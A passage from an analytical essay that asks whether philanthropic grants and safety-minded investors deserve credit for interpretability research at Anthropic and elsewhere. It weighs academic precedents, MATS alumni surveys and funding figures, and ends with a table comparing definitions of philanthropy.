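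Earlier university research is a separate problem for the seeding argument. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe describe how natural language processing researchers had their own interpretability community before a parallel one formed under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They note that the term, in its broad technical sense, covers any study of a model's internals, which these researchers were already doing. McDougall and colleagues cite a 2017 study of neurons by Bau and others and a 2019 study of attention heads by Elena Voita and others, both from well before Open Philanthropy's 2021 call.

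Universities would not necessarily have extracted the 34 million features from Claude. Two years passed between the small dictionary that Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained and the much larger ones of 2023, and academic researchers couldn't access the internals of Claude or GPT-4. But this is a reason to credit Anthropic more than the donors, because Anthropic had both the interest and the access.

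Academics and safety researchers also came to work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, Apollo, MATS, Northeastern and Harvard. Open Philanthropy had funded several of these organisations, and its grants probably helped connect the two groups. But by then the labs had already made their large commitments.

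The labs also had far more money than philanthropic funders. The whole April 2022 sum, the later interpretability grants, the money for MATS and the two grants to Apollo add up to about $36 million. This total overstates philanthropy's contribution, because much of the money went to other subjects and some came after 2024. Even so, it is only 5 per cent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, although Anthropic also spent most of its money on other things.

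Small sums can matter a great deal early on. Cunningham and colleagues needed very little computing to produce evidence that Anthropic found useful, and a large budget would not have made that evidence more useful. But Anthropic already had its own working autoencoder, so without the grants it might have needed a few more months to test the method on models with several layers.

### Would companies have found these people anyway?

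A reader named Henry commented on Matthews's article that he thought AI companies would probably have worked on interpretability even without the safety movement, "because customers don't want a black box". Another reader replied that it was better for something to happen earlier, even if it would have happened anyway.

Henry's conclusion is stronger than the reason he gives for it. Customers had disliked black boxes for years before 2024, and none of the three labs named a customer who had asked for its project. But a lab can have its own reasons for wanting interpretability, as Anthropic has had since its founding.

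The best evidence on trainees comes from surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) asked former participants about their work after the programme. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, 68 per cent had published alignment research, and 78 per cent of these credited MATS at least partly. About 53 per cent of all respondents had therefore published and given MATS some credit. "At least partly" could mean anything from a useful introduction to a whole career, so the figure doesn't show how many would have published nothing without MATS.

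Another analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, found that alumni named professional connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills. It also warned that satisfied alumni were more likely to respond, so the survey probably overstates the programme's effect. The alumni's answers suggest that MATS often helped employers notice people who were already capable. Labs might have found some of them later without the programme.

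Labs also wanted some of these people for ordinary commercial work. Two alumni in the 2024 survey were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a company builds a new model. People with such clearly marketable skills would probably have found jobs without a charity's help, though not necessarily in interpretability.

MATS has a better claim to credit for Apollo Research. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, says it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the founders got to know one another's work there. His statement appears on MATS's own website, but he was in a good position to know. MATS may therefore have helped, through Apollo, to bring Sharkey to Goodfire in time for the Series A, though he might have found another employer without it, as he had earlier at Conjecture.

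### Grants or shares

Dustin Moskovitz's fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and he also bought shares in Anthropic. If he did both partly to make AI safer, it may seem arbitrary to call only the grants philanthropy. His investment helped pay for *Toy Models of Superposition* and the research that followed, which influenced the 2024 projects more directly than most of the grants. However, an investor receives shares that may become very valuable, while a university doesn't have to repay a grant.

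A compromise is to count only the amount an investor gives up for the sake of safety. Suppose a donor pays $10 million for shares that a purely commercial investor would value at $7 million. The donor is in effect making a $3 million gift and a $7 million investment. If the shares later rise to $100 million, that doesn't cancel the gift, because the donor couldn't have counted on the rise.

Nobody has published the figures needed to apply this test to Anthropic. Eric Schmidt, who had invested in many technology companies, bought shares in the same 2021 round as Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, which suggests that the price was not far above what a commercial investor might have paid. The gift may therefore have been small.

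Philanthropy's share of the credit depends heavily on the definition used, even for a single project. The table applies four definitions to Scaling Monosemanticity, each adding to the one before.

| What counts as philanthropy | What it paid for | Was the project philanthropically seeded? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to the project itself | Nothing known | No |
| Grants for earlier research and training | Support for three or four of the 26 authors, and evidence that the method worked on models with several layers | Slightly |
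| Shares bought by non-profits | An unknown part of Anthropic's first $704 million, through the Center for Emerging Risk Research | Somewhat more |
| Shares bought by individual safety donors | Probably most of that $704 million, which also paid for *Toy Models of Superposition* | In substantial part |

Even under the last definition, the project was not entirely philanthropic, because Google and Spark Capital had bought shares in Anthropic by October 2023, while the company was scaling up the method. The definition matters much more for the earlier research. *Toy Models of Superposition* had no known grant, so under this definition the paper changes from a company project to a mostly philanthropic one.

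The broad definition helps identify whose money paid for the research, but it is less useful for judging what donors made possible, because 2021 was a record year for venture capital and a team that had left OpenAI could probably have found other investors. Those investors might have pressed Anthropic harder to spend its money on products. If so, the safety-minded shareholders' main contribution was patience. But Anthropic's founders already wanted to do interpretability research, and no public evidence shows that their investors had to defend it.
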